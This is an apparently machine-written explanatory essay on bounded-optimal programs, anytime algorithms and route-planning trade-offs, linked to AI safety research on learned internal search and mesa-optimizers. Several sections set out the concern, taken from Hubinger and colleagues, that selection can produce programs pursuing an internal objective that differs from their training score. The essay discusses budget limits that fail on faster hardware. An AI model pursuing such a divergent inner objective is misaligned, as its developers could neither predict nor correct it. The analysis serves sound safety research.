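# Learned internal search inside programs tuned for fixed hardware

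## What it means to tune a program for one machine, and why internal search matters

Bounded optimality is a standard for judging programs that must make decisions with limited time and memory. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine would do better, on average, in the environments it is designed for. The idea comes from the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents, which are systems that perceive their surroundings and act on them. Researchers in that field were using the idea informally by the mid-1980s, and Russell and Subramanian defined it formally in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995).

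They offered it as a replacement for the older standard of perfect rationality, under which an agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility (the value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). No program can do this outside trivial environments, because the world changes while the program works out the best action. In chess, for example, a program could find the right move by following every line of play to the end of the game, but this might take 10^50 times too long, and the program would lose on time.

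### Behaviour and the program that produces it

The definition depends on separating what an agent does from how it computes what to do. An agent function maps everything the agent has perceived so far to its action at that moment. It describes the agent's behaviour completely but leaves out the computation that produces it. Waiting counts as an action, so delay is part of the behaviour.

An agent program is the code that produces an agent's behaviour. At each time step, a machine M takes the program, the program's internal state and the latest percept, and returns a new internal state and an action. M can execute only a finite number of instructions per step, so a program that is still calculating when the step ends returns a null action. Running a program l on M yields one particular agent function, and running the same program on a faster machine can yield a different one. M cannot implement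 many functions that a computer could eventually evaluate, because no program on M returns the right action on time.

To compare programs, the designer supplies a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible history of the environment. V(l, M, E) is the utility of the history that follows when M runs l, averaged over a set E of environments according to their probabilities. The bounded-optimal program is then

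l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over all programs l in L_M

where L_M is the set of programs that M can run, and "argmax" picks out the program at which V is highest, as opposed to the highest value itself. Such a program always exists. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, gave the reason in plain words: a finite machine can run only a finite set of programs, and one of them, or a small class of equally good ones, does better than the rest. A chess computer with eight megabytes of program memory has about 67 million bits to fill, which allows two to the power of 67 million programs. A much smaller number of these play legal chess, and at least one has the best expected score under tournament rules. Russell and Subramanian left the identity of that program open, though for much simpler agents they proved which program wins under several kinds of deadline.

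### Why a fixed machine looks like a safeguard

A chess program that searches to the end of the game comes closer to being usable as computers get faster. An open-ended problem solver also improves with faster hardware, without being redesigned. The definition of l_opt, by contrast, specifies a particular machine, M. V scores each program only on its performance at M's speed, so what the program would do on a machine ten times faster doesn't count. A designer who fears a system that improves without limit might therefore reasonably prefer to ask for the best program at this speed and deadline, and expect it to be unremarkable under other conditions.

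Writers on AI safety have found related limits attractive. *Task AGI*, an Alignment Forum entry, describes a system that follows limited orders, each achievable with bounded effort, as opposed to goals that more effort always advances further. In the 2018 EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler treats AI systems as providers of services, each done in bounded time with bounded resources. Recent evidence also suggests that a limit during training can carry over into behaviour. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained language models under a fixed cap on answer length and found that accuracy rose near the cap, then stopped improving when the models had more room.

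Russell and Subramanian speculated, however, that on machines neither very small nor very powerful, good designs would stay stable across fairly wide variations in speed and size. They had in mind a looser standard than strict bounded optimality, under which a program need only match every rival when its own machine is made faster or larger by some constant factor. If they are right, a program tuned for this year's machine may be close to the right design for a much faster one, and naming the machine in the definition restricts the result less than it appears to.

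### A program that can store its answers or search for them

Suppose a program receives two junctions on a road map and must return the quickest travel time between them before a deadline. Its designer can compute the answer for every pair in advance and store the answers in a table, so that the program reads one entry at run time. For a town with 100 junctions, the table has 9,900 entries, which take up very little memory.

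The alternative is to store only the map and search it on each request. Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method, keeps a list of the junctions it has reached, with the best travel time found so far for each. It repeatedly takes the nearest junction off the list and checks whether the roads leading out of it offer a quicker way to its neighbours. It stops when it takes the destination off the list, and the answer is exact.

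On a large map the choice has real costs. Bast, Delling and colleagues (2015), in *Route Planning in Transportation Networks*, compared these two methods and many intermediate ones on the road network of Western Europe, which has 18 million junctions. Four of their results show the range:

| Method | Memory (GiB) | Preparation | Junctions examined per request | Average time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
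| Dijkstra's algorithm | 0.4 | none | 9.3 million | 2.2 seconds |
| Contraction hierarchies | 0.4 | 5 minutes | 280 | 110 microseconds |
| Hub labels | 18.8 | 37 minutes | none | 0.56 microseconds |
| Full table | 1.2 million | 145 hours | none | 0.06 microseconds |

Contraction hierarchies add shortcuts to the map so a search can skip minor junctions. Hub labels store the distances from each junction to a few important ones and combine them on request. The figures in the row for the full table were calculated rather than measured, because the table would need more than a petabyte of working memory.

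Bast and colleagues concluded that there is no best technique. Bounded optimality fixes the machine and the deadline, which makes it possible to say which technique is best under those limits. With one gibibyte of memory and a millisecond per request, contraction hierarchies are the only one of these four techniques that qualifies. With 32 gibibytes and a single microsecond, only hub labels do. V does not include preparation time, because the designer spends it before the program starts to run. Preparation can take a long time. In *Traffic-Aware Navigation in Road Networks* (2026), one method that stores alternative routes needed almost 66 hours of preparation for just 1,000 pairs of places, while Dijkstra's algorithm needed none. The definition therefore favours storage wherever memory allows it, provided that the environment does not change. If traffic changes the travel times every morning,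 a table that takes six days to fill is out of date before it is finished.

*Internal search* is a process inside a program that forms or compares candidate plans or answers before the program acts. A *heuristic* is a rule that maps a situation to an action or an estimate without comparing alternatives at run time. A route-finder might use the rule "take the road that points most nearly at the destination". The distinction is not sharp. A lookup with hub labels examines no roads, but it does take the smallest of a handful of stored sums, and researchers disagree about how much the word "search" should cover. Searches can also use heuristics. The A* algorithm, for example, is Dijkstra's algorithm with an estimate of the remaining distance added to each junction's score, which steers the search towards the destination. A program that contains a heuristic may therefore also search.

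### Search that nobody chose

An engineer who installs Dijkstra's algorithm in a program knows that the program searches, but a designer who writes no route-finding code and instead sets up a process that tries out programs, scores them and keeps the best may not know whether the resulting program does. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls such a process the *base optimizer*. In machine learning it is usually gradient descent, which adjusts the numerical parameters of a neural network in small steps that improve its score. The resulting program is a *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" is Greek for "below", as "meta" is for "above") if it runs its own optimization process toward an objective that it represents explicitly. This is a stricter condition than internal search alone.

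Whether a program optimizes depends on its internal structure, not on how useful it is. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very well but runs no optimization algorithm; its designer did all the searching. A full table of travel times is likewise useful without running an optimization algorithm.

A program that searches and one that looks up stored answers can get the same score. Suppose the machine has ten-second time steps and enough memory for either route-finder. Dijkstra's algorithm and the full table then return the same answer at the same step for every request, so they implement the same agent function. V depends on a program only through its agent function, so the two programs get the same score, and both can be bounded-optimal. Which one the designer gets depends on which programs the base optimizer can reach and on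 any bias it has toward short or fast ones.

The designer chose a machine, a deadline and a score, but the selection process may have produced a program that searches, even though the designer never asked for one. Hubinger and colleagues call this unintended optimization. They warn that it could lead a system to take extreme actions outside the scope of its intended behaviour, particularly if the objective inside the program differs from the score used to select it. A program tuned for one machine carries a further risk. Unlike a lookup table, a loop that compares candidates can often improve its answer by running for longer, so moving the program to faster hardware or relaxing the deadline might produce stronger plans than any the designer tested.

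*Task (AI goal)*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, contains an early version of the concern. It argues that giving a system a limited goal is not enough, because every subprocess must be limited too. Its example is a subprocess that tries to improve memory efficiency as far as possible. Russell's 2017 account of a good bounded agent does little to ease this concern, because it favours a general process for controlling search over a separate hand-made algorithm for each game. The process estimates the value of each computation it could perform next and performs the most valuable. The concern is no longer only theoretical, since *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents evidence of search-like planning in a network that learned the puzzle game Sokoban with no planner built in.

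### Three questions that need separate answers

To judge how much to worry about a program, a designer needs to know whether it searches, whether the search improves with more computation, and whether the search works on problems for which the base optimizer did not select it. A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next, as the route-finder shows.

A program's *performance profile* is the quality of its answer as a function of the computation it has used. For a program that runs several decision procedures in turn, Russell and Subramanian define the profile at time t as the quality of the best procedure finished by then, so it never falls. *Any Time Probabilistic Reasoning for Sensor Validation* (2013) contrasts one-shot algorithms, which return nothing useful until they finish, with anytime algorithms, which a user can interrupt at any point for an answer that improves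 with time. Dijkstra's algorithm is one-shot. On the European map, it returns nothing for about two seconds and then gives the exact answer.

A program can also search but stop after a fixed amount of work. For example, selection under a tight deadline might produce a route-finder that examines exactly 1,000 junctions and then picks a route towards the most promising one. It searches, because it compares alternatives, but the limit of 1,000 is fixed in its code. On a machine ten times faster, it would give the same answers sooner, and its answers for long journeys would be just as poor.

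Without the limit, the program keeps examining junctions until the deadline. It then gets longer journeys right as the allowed time grows, so the answer to the question about computation becomes yes. The program may still be useless in another city. Arc flags, a method that Bast and colleagues describe, divides the map into regions and marks each road with the regions it leads to by a quickest route. The search then ignores every road not marked for the destination's region. This is exact and fast on the original map. If a new bridge opens, the old marks can exclude roads that the new best route needs, and the search will ignore those roads however long it runs.

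*General search* accepts many different problems or goals and returns a plan for each. Dijkstra's algorithm qualifies within its domain when the map is an input, because it is correct on any network whose distances are not negative. With a deadline, however, generality becomes a matter of degree. Bast and colleagues report that most of the fast methods work well on real road networks but are hardly faster than Dijkstra's algorithm on some other kinds of network. A program that is correct on every network may therefore meet its deadline only on the kinds it was tuned for.

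Selecting a program for one narrow task can still produce a general program. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a base optimizer that favours short programs and has to find one that solves a single long, complicated maze. A program that lists every turn would be long, while a procedure for finding a path through any maze is fairly short, so the optimizer might select a program that solves all mazes.

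## What a deadline selects in the theory of bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian proved which program is best for a simple kind of agent that chooses from a list of decision procedures. Each procedure takes in the situation and recommends an action. It has a quality q, the average reward for following its recommendation, and a run time t. An agent program is an ordered list of these procedures. The machine runs them one after another on the same input, and when time runs out it takes the action recommended by the finished procedure with the highest q. The next decision starts from scratch.

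Their main illustration is a mail sorter that has to read the postcode on each letter and pick a bin before the next letter arrives. They also use a smaller example with three procedures, which is enough to show most of the theory:

| Procedure | Quality | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.2 | 2 seconds |
| r2 | 0.5 | 5 seconds |
| r3 | 0.7 | 7 seconds |

### A deadline known in advance

By Theorem 1, when the deadline is fixed and known, a program that runs only the highest-quality procedure that can finish in time is bounded-optimal. With a five-second deadline, that procedure is r2, and the score is 0.5. The sequence r1 r2 r3 scores only 0.2, because r1 takes the first two seconds and r2 would then need until the seventh. Having r1's answer early has no benefit, since acting before the deadline earns no extra reward.

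Suppose the machine is four times faster and the deadline is still five seconds. r2 finishes after 1.25 seconds and scores 0.5 as before. The sequence finishes all three procedures in 3.5 seconds and scores 0.7. This would encourage a designer who wants a program that won't improve on better hardware. With the deadline known, r2 scored 0.3 more than the sequence on the original machine, and only the sequence gains from the extra speed.

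However, Theorem 1 allows a bounded-optimal program to contain more than one procedure. If a program runs r2 and then r3 on the original machine, r2 finishes exactly at the deadline and r3 never runs, so the score is 0.5, the same as for r2 alone. On the faster machine, both finish within three seconds and the score is 0.7. A known deadline penalises time spent before the useful procedure, but adding procedures after it does not lower the score. Unless the base optimizer favours short programs, it therefore has no reason to choose r2 alone over r2 r3.

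A time penalty breaks this tie. Theorem 2 covers environments that have no deadline but subtract an amount c from the score for each second. The best program is again a single procedure, the one with the highest value of q − ct. If c is 0.05, r3 scores 0.35 and r2 scores 0.25. Running r2 followed by r3 scores 0.1, because the machine now runs the whole list and the penalty applies to the total time.

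### A deadline that could fall at any moment

In many settings the agent does not know when it will have to act. Russell and Subramanian model this with a probability distribution over deadlines. They assume the agent receives a signal when the deadline arrives, so it can act on its best answer so far. They leave aside the case without a signal, in which an agent that keeps thinking may miss the deadline.

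The value of a sequence s is then an average over the times at which the deadline could fall:

V(s) = Σ P(the deadline falls between the end of procedure i and the end of procedure i+1) × Q_i

where Q_i is the highest quality among the first i procedures. For the last procedure in the list, the interval has no upper end.

Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time from 0 to 10 seconds. In the sequence r1 r2 r3, r1 finishes at 2 seconds and r2 at 7, while r3 would finish at 14. The agent has r1's answer with probability 0.5, r2's with probability 0.3, and otherwise no answer. If r1's answer has value 0.2 and r2's has value 0.5, the expected value of the sequence is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

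Running r2 alone also scores 0.25. Quality in this example rises in proportion to run time, so under a uniform deadline the benefit of having r1's answer early exactly equals the loss from delaying r2. Other distributions favour a sequence. If the deadline is equally likely to be 3 or 10 seconds, r1 followed by r3 scores 0.45, while the best single procedure, r3, scores 0.35.

Russell and Subramanian prove that there is always an optimal sequence that runs its procedures in order of increasing quality, and that adding a better procedure at the end never lowers the score. Some optimal program therefore ends with the best procedure on the list, even if the machine never has time to finish it. Under the uniform deadline, r1 r2 and r1 r2 r3 both score 0.25, so tests on this machine would not show which does better on a faster one. On a machine four times faster, r1 r2 scores 0.44 and r1 r2 r3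 scores 0.57.

A simulation of the mail sorter used 40 neural networks with different run times, where slower networks read more accurately. The sorter worked best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the optimal sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The sequence's advantage grew as the gaps between letters became less predictable.

### Programs that need only a faster machine

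Strict bounded optimality can turn on details of one machine that matter little to the overall design. Theorists who study the running time of algorithms usually ignore constant factors for a similar reason, and Russell and Subramanian adapted the practice to agents in the looser standard behind their speculation about stable designs. They call a program l *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there is some number k for which

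V(l, kM, E) ≥ V(l', M, E) for every program l'

where kM is the machine M made k times faster. This is the average-case version. Most of their results use a worst-case version, which compares programs on the least favourable environment at each level of complexity and ignores the simplest environments.

With a five-second deadline, r1 r2 r3 meets the average-case standard with k = 1.4, since at that speed r2 finishes at exactly five seconds. r1 alone never meets it, because it scores 0.2 at any speed. r2 alone meets it with k = 1. The definition compares the program on a faster machine with other programs on the original machine, so a program can qualify even if extra speed never improves its score.

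The standard is harder to meet when one program has to serve many deadlines. Russell and Subramanian call a program *universal* if it is asymptotically bounded-optimal for every deadline, time cost or deadline distribution in a given family. r2 is not universal, because r3 scores 0.7 with a seven-second deadline and r2 cannot reach that score however much it is sped up.

A universal program joins the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, in that order. In the example, no procedure finishes within 1 second, r1 is best for 2 and 4 seconds, and r3 is best for 8, so the universal program begins with r1, r1, r3. On the original machine with the uniform deadline, it scores only 0.16, because r3 would not finish until second 11. On a machine four times faster, it has r1's answer after half a second and r3's after 2.75 seconds. At every moment, its answer is at least as good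 as that of the sequence r1 r2 on the original machine.

Russell and Subramanian prove that a factor of four is always enough if each part is the best program for its own deadline. The program also needs a stopping condition, which can be a signal at the deadline or, where the loss from delay is known, a target quality set by the designer.

### What it costs not to know the deadline

The doubling construction comes from work by Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein on two kinds of algorithm. A *contract algorithm* needs to know in advance how long it may run, and may have nothing to return before that time is up. An *interruptible algorithm* can return an answer whenever someone asks. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002) note in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* that contract algorithms are often easier to design, but may not be able to use the spare time if the request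 comes late. r2 has the same limitation.

Running a contract algorithm repeatedly, with time limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, makes it interruptible. These runs end at 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds. The worst time for an interruption is just before a run ends. Just before second 15, the longest finished run is the 4-second one, so the program has taken about 3.75 times as long as that answer required. This ratio approaches four as the limits keep doubling. The limit of four is called the acceleration ratio, and *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) explains it as how much faster the processor would have to be to make up for not knowing the deadline.

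Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, looked for the best schedules, and Bernstein and colleagues credit them with the proof that no schedule on one processor can have a ratio below four. Doubling is essentially the only way to reach it, according to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025). With m processors working in parallel, Bernstein and colleagues proved that the best ratio is

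(m + 1)^((m + 1)/m) / m

This is about 2.6 for two processors and 1.4 for ten, and it approaches one as the number of processors grows. Making a program interruptible therefore adds very little overhead on highly parallel hardware.

A forecast of the deadline also lowers the ratio. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) starts from an earlier result for a single predicted time, in which the scheduler shifts the doubling sequence so that one run ends exactly at that time. The ratio is then two if the prediction is right and at most four if it is wrong. But an interruption even slightly before the predicted time loses the last run and pushes the ratio back to nearly four. If the forecast is a probability distribution, the best guaranteed ratio that keeps the same worst-case limit is 4 ln 2, or about 2.77. *Learning-Augmented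 Online Bidding in Stochastic Settings* (2025) covers forecasts that change during the run, with the scheduler recomputing the remaining schedule after each change.

These schedules are costly because every run starts again from nothing. The cost should be lower if later work can build on earlier work, as it does when a language model reasons in writing before it answers. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, trained a small model on about 40,000 mathematics problems in this setting. They cut its reasoning off at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens (word fragments), had it answer from what it had written so far, and rewarded correct answers. The training objective was

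Σ P_j × (average reward after b_j tokens)

where P_j is the weight on budget b_j. This has the same form as Russell and Subramanian's value for an uncertain deadline.

Qi and colleagues trained versions of a model with different weights on the possible token budgets, and compared them with a model trained by a standard method for the full 8,000 tokens only. All their versions did better at every budget. Training for an uncertain budget cannot explain the whole gain, because one version trained for the full length only and still beat the standard method, which the researchers attribute to other changes in the training. Their versions reached similar accuracy at large budgets, whichever weights they trained with. Preparing for early interruption therefore reduced accuracy at the full budget only slightly, probably because the model keeps its earlier reasoning and continues from it. In the three-procedure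 example, by contrast, r1 can delay r2 past the deadline.

However, fixed weights may not be ideal. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) criticises them for not changing as the model becomes more capable.

### What the theorems leave open about each procedure

Russell and Subramanian treat every decision procedure as a black box with a quality and a run time. The procedure r2, for example, could be a heuristic, a table of stored answers, or a search that stops after five seconds. Theorem 1 shows that one procedure is enough, but that procedure may compare thousands of plans before it returns an answer, so the theorem does not establish whether the winning program searches.

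The same is true when a learning process finds the procedures. Russell and Subramanian consider a learner that finds a nearly best procedure for each run time and estimates its quality. If each procedure is within ε of the best possible and each estimate is within ε_q of the truth, the resulting program scores at most ε + 2ε_q below the optimum. This holds with high probability, given enough training examples. The proof does not depend on how the procedures work.

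An example in Orton (2023), *Computationally Bounded Rationality From Three Perspectives*, explains why general theories in this area describe so little of the insides of programs. Suppose a theory described the best program with limited computation for every game. One possible game is to factor large integers, so the theory would have to describe the best factoring program, which is a very hard problem in complexity theory. Researchers usually study one aspect of limited computation at a time instead. In one of Orton's models, players memorise strong moves before a game but have limited memory for them. The model yields efficient algorithms for choosing what to memorise against a given opponent, but it assumes that preparation takes the form of storage.

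Later work also considers agents that replace their own computation with stored results. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) gives the example of a system that often has to compute a Fourier transform, a standard operation in signal processing. Even after it has learned the right algorithm, a language model may need thousands of tokens to carry it out. Building the operation into the model's parameters or handing it to a specialised tool would be much faster. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts the effort of deciding what to build and keep as part of the agent's work. This work takes the agent's own time, unlike a designer's preparation, which V leaves out.

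### Three ways to build in a budget

Suppose that r2 is a search, and that it completes 100 rounds of comparison in its five seconds. The designer or the base optimizer could have set that limit in at least three ways. They produce the same behaviour on the original machine but differ on one that is four times faster:

| Limit | Rounds on the faster machine | Time used | Change needed to use the spare time |
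|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of layers | 100 | 1.25 seconds | Add layers and train again |
| Step counter | 100 | 1.25 seconds | Raise one number |
| Clock check | 400 | 5 seconds | None |

In a network with a fixed number of layers, each layer transforms the output of the one before, and the last layer produces the answer. If each round of the search takes up one layer, the network cannot run more rounds than it has layers. The limit is less firm if a larger program calls the network repeatedly. For example, a language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, but it can write more tokens before it answers.

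A step counter stops a loop after a set number of rounds, as the route-finder's limit of 1,000 junctions does. *SubTokenTest* (2026) describes one for language models that holds the written reasoning to an exact number of tokens. If the model would end its reasoning early, the controller adds "Wait" so it continues, and if the reasoning runs over, the controller cuts it off. The reasoning stays the same length on faster hardware, but anyone who can edit the limit can change that length.

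Extra rounds are useful only if they improve the answer. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) describes a way to test this for language models. The method cuts off the written reasoning at several lengths, prompts the model for an answer at each, and records the average quality at each length, which gives a performance profile. A designer could use the same method on other programs with a step counter by setting the limit below and then above its original value.

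A program with a clock check runs its loop until a set time has passed. Chess programs usually play under this kind of limit. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes a rating list that allows about four seconds per move on a reference machine. At 9.2 million positions a second, a program searches 36.8 million positions per move. On a machine twice as fast, it would search about 74 million in the same time. A program with a clock check can therefore improve on new hardware with no change to its code or deadline.

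V is the same for all three versions of r2, but the programs' abilities narrow the choice. For example, a network cannot base its limit on a clock if it cannot read one. To rule out improvement on faster hardware, the designer has to examine how the program stops or test it on a faster machine.

### If good designs stay good on faster machines

Russell and Subramanian excluded the smallest and the most powerful machines from their speculation about stable designs. A slight change in speed or memory might call for a different design on a very small machine, while a program on a very powerful machine could compute the perfect answer in time.

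The three-procedure example shows that a design has to turn extra speed into better answers to stay good as machines get faster. On a machine four times faster, r3 finishes within the five-second deadline and scores 0.7. r2 is then no longer asymptotically bounded-optimal, because no further increase in speed would take it above 0.5. The program r1 r2 r3 meets the standard on both machines. If the speculation is right, a search for a good program on one machine, not necessarily the best, could often find one that improves on faster machines.

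Chess provides some evidence, though it comes from making machines slower. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the modern program Stockfish 8 would still have a rating of about 3,000 with the computing power of a 1997 desktop computer. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue supercomputer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. By the same estimate, Stockfish 8 would play at Kasparov's level on a desktop processor available in 1994. Its design thus stayed strong with 100 to 1,000 times less computation.

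This doesn't show that Stockfish was the best possible design for those older machines. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes a fairer test using the modern program that plays best on very small computers, limited to the old machine's memory. Stockfish's record supports the idea that a search can remain a good design over a wide range of speeds. But people designed Stockfish to search, so its record gives no direct evidence about whether gradient descent would find a search.

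## The case that selection favours internal search

A base optimizer can improve a program by tuning its response to each kind of situation, or by giving it a procedure that works out a response at run time. Hubinger and colleagues argue that providing the procedure becomes the better use of optimization power as situations become more varied, and they support this with a small mathematical model.

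### Spreading effort over many situations

The model measures effort in bits of *optimization power*. One bit halves a set of options, so singling out the best of 1,024 options takes ten bits. The model has four quantities:

- P is the number of bits the base optimizer can spend, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.
- N is the number of different kinds of situation in the environment, each of which calls for completely different behaviour.
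- x is the number of bits the finished program contributes by searching each time it has to act.
- f(x) is the number of bits the base optimizer must spend to find a program that can search this well.

The base optimizer spends the rest of its budget, P − f(x), on tuning the program's behaviour, and has to divide it among N kinds of situation. The search works only on the situation at hand, so all x bits go there. The model assumes that the base optimizer picks the amount of search that gives each situation the largest total:

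x* = argmax [(P − f(x))/N + x], with f(x) no larger than P

Hubinger and colleagues give no values for P or f, so the numbers here are only an illustration. If P is 10,000 bits and f(x) is 10x², each further bit of search uses more of the budget than the last. The best amount of search is N/20 bits, until search uses up the whole budget.

| Kinds of situation (N) | Best x | Total bits per situation | Total with x capped at 4 | Total without search |
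|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 500.5 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 200 | 10 | 55 | 53.2 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 8.9 | 5 |

Search makes little difference when there are only 20 kinds of situation. With 2,000, tuning alone gives each kind only five bits of optimization, and the base optimizer does best by putting everything into search. In general, x bits of search are worthwhile when the optimization needed to produce them, f(x), is less than Nx, the amount needed to tune x more bits into each of the N kinds of situation separately.

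The capped column applies to a program with a fixed compute budget. Hubinger and colleagues note that x has some maximum because the program has limited computation. If a program tries options one at a time, four bits of search means comparing 16 options and ten bits means comparing 1,024. A deadline that allows only 16 comparisons reduces the benefit of search at N = 200 from 5 bits to 3.2, but search still does better. If that program stops by checking a clock, a machine four times faster lets it compare 64 options, which adds two bits in every situation.

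Some tasks practically require computation at run time. A reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of Hubinger and colleagues' argument, proposed a game that shows why. Two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string. After each turn, the string is replaced by its hash, a scrambled version with no pattern that anyone knows how to exploit. The first player wins if the string begins with a 1 after ten turns. Nothing about a position indicates who is ahead, so a player has to compute the continuations or look up stored answers. There are only 1,024 ways to play this game, so a table of answers would work. A table would be far too large for the reader's one-player version, which starts from a random string.

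Most tasks have more pattern than this, and heuristics can exploit it. Hubinger and colleagues themselves thought in 2019 that tuned heuristics were generally the better choice for many models of the time, because developers used vastly more computation to train a model than to run it. Their main examples in favour of search were chess, Go and shogi, where the best programs used a hand-written tree search.

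### What the model takes for granted

The model assumes that every kind of situation needs completely distinct behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues admit that N is vague, since one can divide an environment into situations at several levels. A reader of the forum version pointed to GPT-2, an early language model that did well on many tasks by predicting the next piece of text in all of them. Shared behaviour lowers the effective value of N. If 200 kinds of situation fall into 20 groups, and each group needs only one response, the table's first row applies, and search adds half a bit to 500.

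The model also assumes that f does not depend on N, so a search procedure is equally hard to find however varied the environment is. This would be true of a completely general method, but efficient searches usually rely on knowledge of the problem. For example, finding the longest path through a network is easy if the network has no loops and very hard in general. A reader of the forum version rejected the assumption because the base optimizer would have to build such knowledge into the search. The authors replied that f need only be relatively independent of N, and that environments differ mainly in how much search they need.

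This disagreement matters because the argument from diversity fails if f(x) rises in proportion to N, the number of kinds of situation. For example, if f(x) is 10x² for 20 kinds and 100x² for 200, the best amount of search stays at one bit however large N becomes, and search never adds more than half a bit.

The smooth curve for f leaves out the difficulty of building a search algorithm by gradient descent, where each small step has to raise the score or at least not lower it much. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it does any good. We can represent this roughly by adding a fixed overhead of 1,000 bits to any search. With N = 200, the best search then gives 50 bits, the same as no search. With x capped at 4, it gives 48.2 bits, which is worse than no search. A fixed budget therefore weakens the case for search more when search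 needs a large overhead before it helps.

It is also unclear how to count the bits that gradient descent supplies. One suggestion in the forum discussion was to measure the fraction of all parameter settings that would score at least as well as the trained network. If one setting in 1,024 would, training has supplied ten bits. Nobody there used this method to estimate P or f for a real network, so the model gives a reason to expect more search in more varied environments but does not predict how varied an environment must be before search appears.

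### Short programs that replace long ones

The argument from compression can apply even when N is one. In the single-maze example of Hubinger and colleagues, the choice is between a list of turns and a general path-finder. Suppose each turn is left or right, which takes one bit to record, and the path-finder takes 2,000 bits. The list is shorter for a route with 500 turns, but the path-finder is shorter for a route with 5,000.

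The path-finder can be short because it reads the maze at run time and doesn't have to store it. This kind of compression requires many cases to share some structure. Hubinger and colleagues give chess, Go and shogi as favourable examples, since one strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works for an enormous number of positions. A classifier that has to learn random labels can't be compressed this way, because the labels have no shared structure.

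In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger described choosing between a lookup table and a search as a trade-off between space and time, as it is for the route-finders. He expected learned search to be more likely when more computation is available at run time.

On a fixed machine, little memory and a generous deadline can favour search even if the base optimizer has no preference for short programs, while plenty of memory and a tight deadline favour a lookup table. Hubinger and colleagues accordingly conjecture that a penalty on running time would work against mesa-optimizers.

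When both programs fit, the argument holds only if the base optimizer prefers the shorter one and search is short in the form the base optimizer uses to store programs. A path-finder can be written in a few lines of code, but a neural network has to express it in numerical weights. Hubinger said on AXRP that he did not know how simple search is in that form. He guessed that it was not very hard to encode, but had no strong results to support this.

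### Searches that produce their own shortcuts

Comparing every possible plan is rarely practical. A task with ten steps and ten options at each step has ten billion plans. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, argued that a program with a fixed compute budget would do better to use it on something other than search. John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) replied two days later in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*. Wentworth thought that sceptics were picturing search as generating whole plans and discarding the bad ones, whereas efficient searches work mostly on simpler versions of the problem and on its parts.

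One general way to simplify a problem is *relaxation*, in which the program ignores some of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the solution to guide its work on the full problem. The distance estimate in A* can come from relaxation. A traveller who could ignore the roads would go in a straight line, so A* can use straight-line distance to judge which junctions look promising. In Wentworth's example, a person planning a trip to the grocery store first looks only for a free slot in the calendar, then picks a shop near wherever they will be at that time.

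Each of these heuristics is specific to its problem, but relaxation can produce both. A program that contained a method like relaxation would not need to store a separate heuristic for every problem. Wentworth adds that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance is useful for most pairs of places on a road map, so a program can learn it once and use it for many destinations.

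The other part of the argument is that problems often divide into smaller problems of the same kind. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route-finder looks for ways to reach San Francisco or Sacramento first. If it accepts any start and destination, it can call itself on each part of the route. If the ten-step task has a known halfway point, the program can plan each half separately and compare 200,000 half-plans instead of ten billion full ones. If it has to try ten possible halfway points, it still compares only two million. A search written only for Seattle could not call itself on the smaller problems, so Wentworth expects selection to favour one that accepts many goals.

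Guidance can save a lot of work, as contraction hierarchies do on road maps, but engineers prepare those shortcuts in advance. A program that invents its own heuristics at run time must do so before the deadline. It must also choose which constraints to ignore, and a commenter on Wentworth's post doubted that "relax the problem" was a clear enough instruction. Relaxation shows that general methods for producing heuristics exist, but gradient descent may not find one, and a program under a tight deadline may not have time to use it.

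Thane Ruthenis, another commenter on the post, raised a point that Wentworth agreed was missing. Agents in the real world often face problems unlike any they have met before, so they cannot have memorised even roughly correct responses. If failure is fatal, this puts direct pressure on them to be general, apart from any preference for compact programs. The same pressure could arise when a designer selects a program for one machine, because the score V covers every situation in E but the base optimizer can usually test programs on only a sample.

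When programs face new situations, selection favours whatever works in them, which need not be search. A reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* pointed out that search generalises well only if the program can identify its options, predicts their consequences accurately and evaluates those consequences correctly. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, had the rules of each game built in, so its predictions about legal moves and their results were always right. A program that has learned its own model of the world may predict badly in an unfamiliar situation, and comparing more plans will not correct the predictions.

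### What Vendrov accepted

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Vendrov agreed that general methods such as relaxation were a strong reason to expect training to select something like A*. Because of the post, Vendrov thought it substantially more likely that such algorithms would emerge despite the computation they require.

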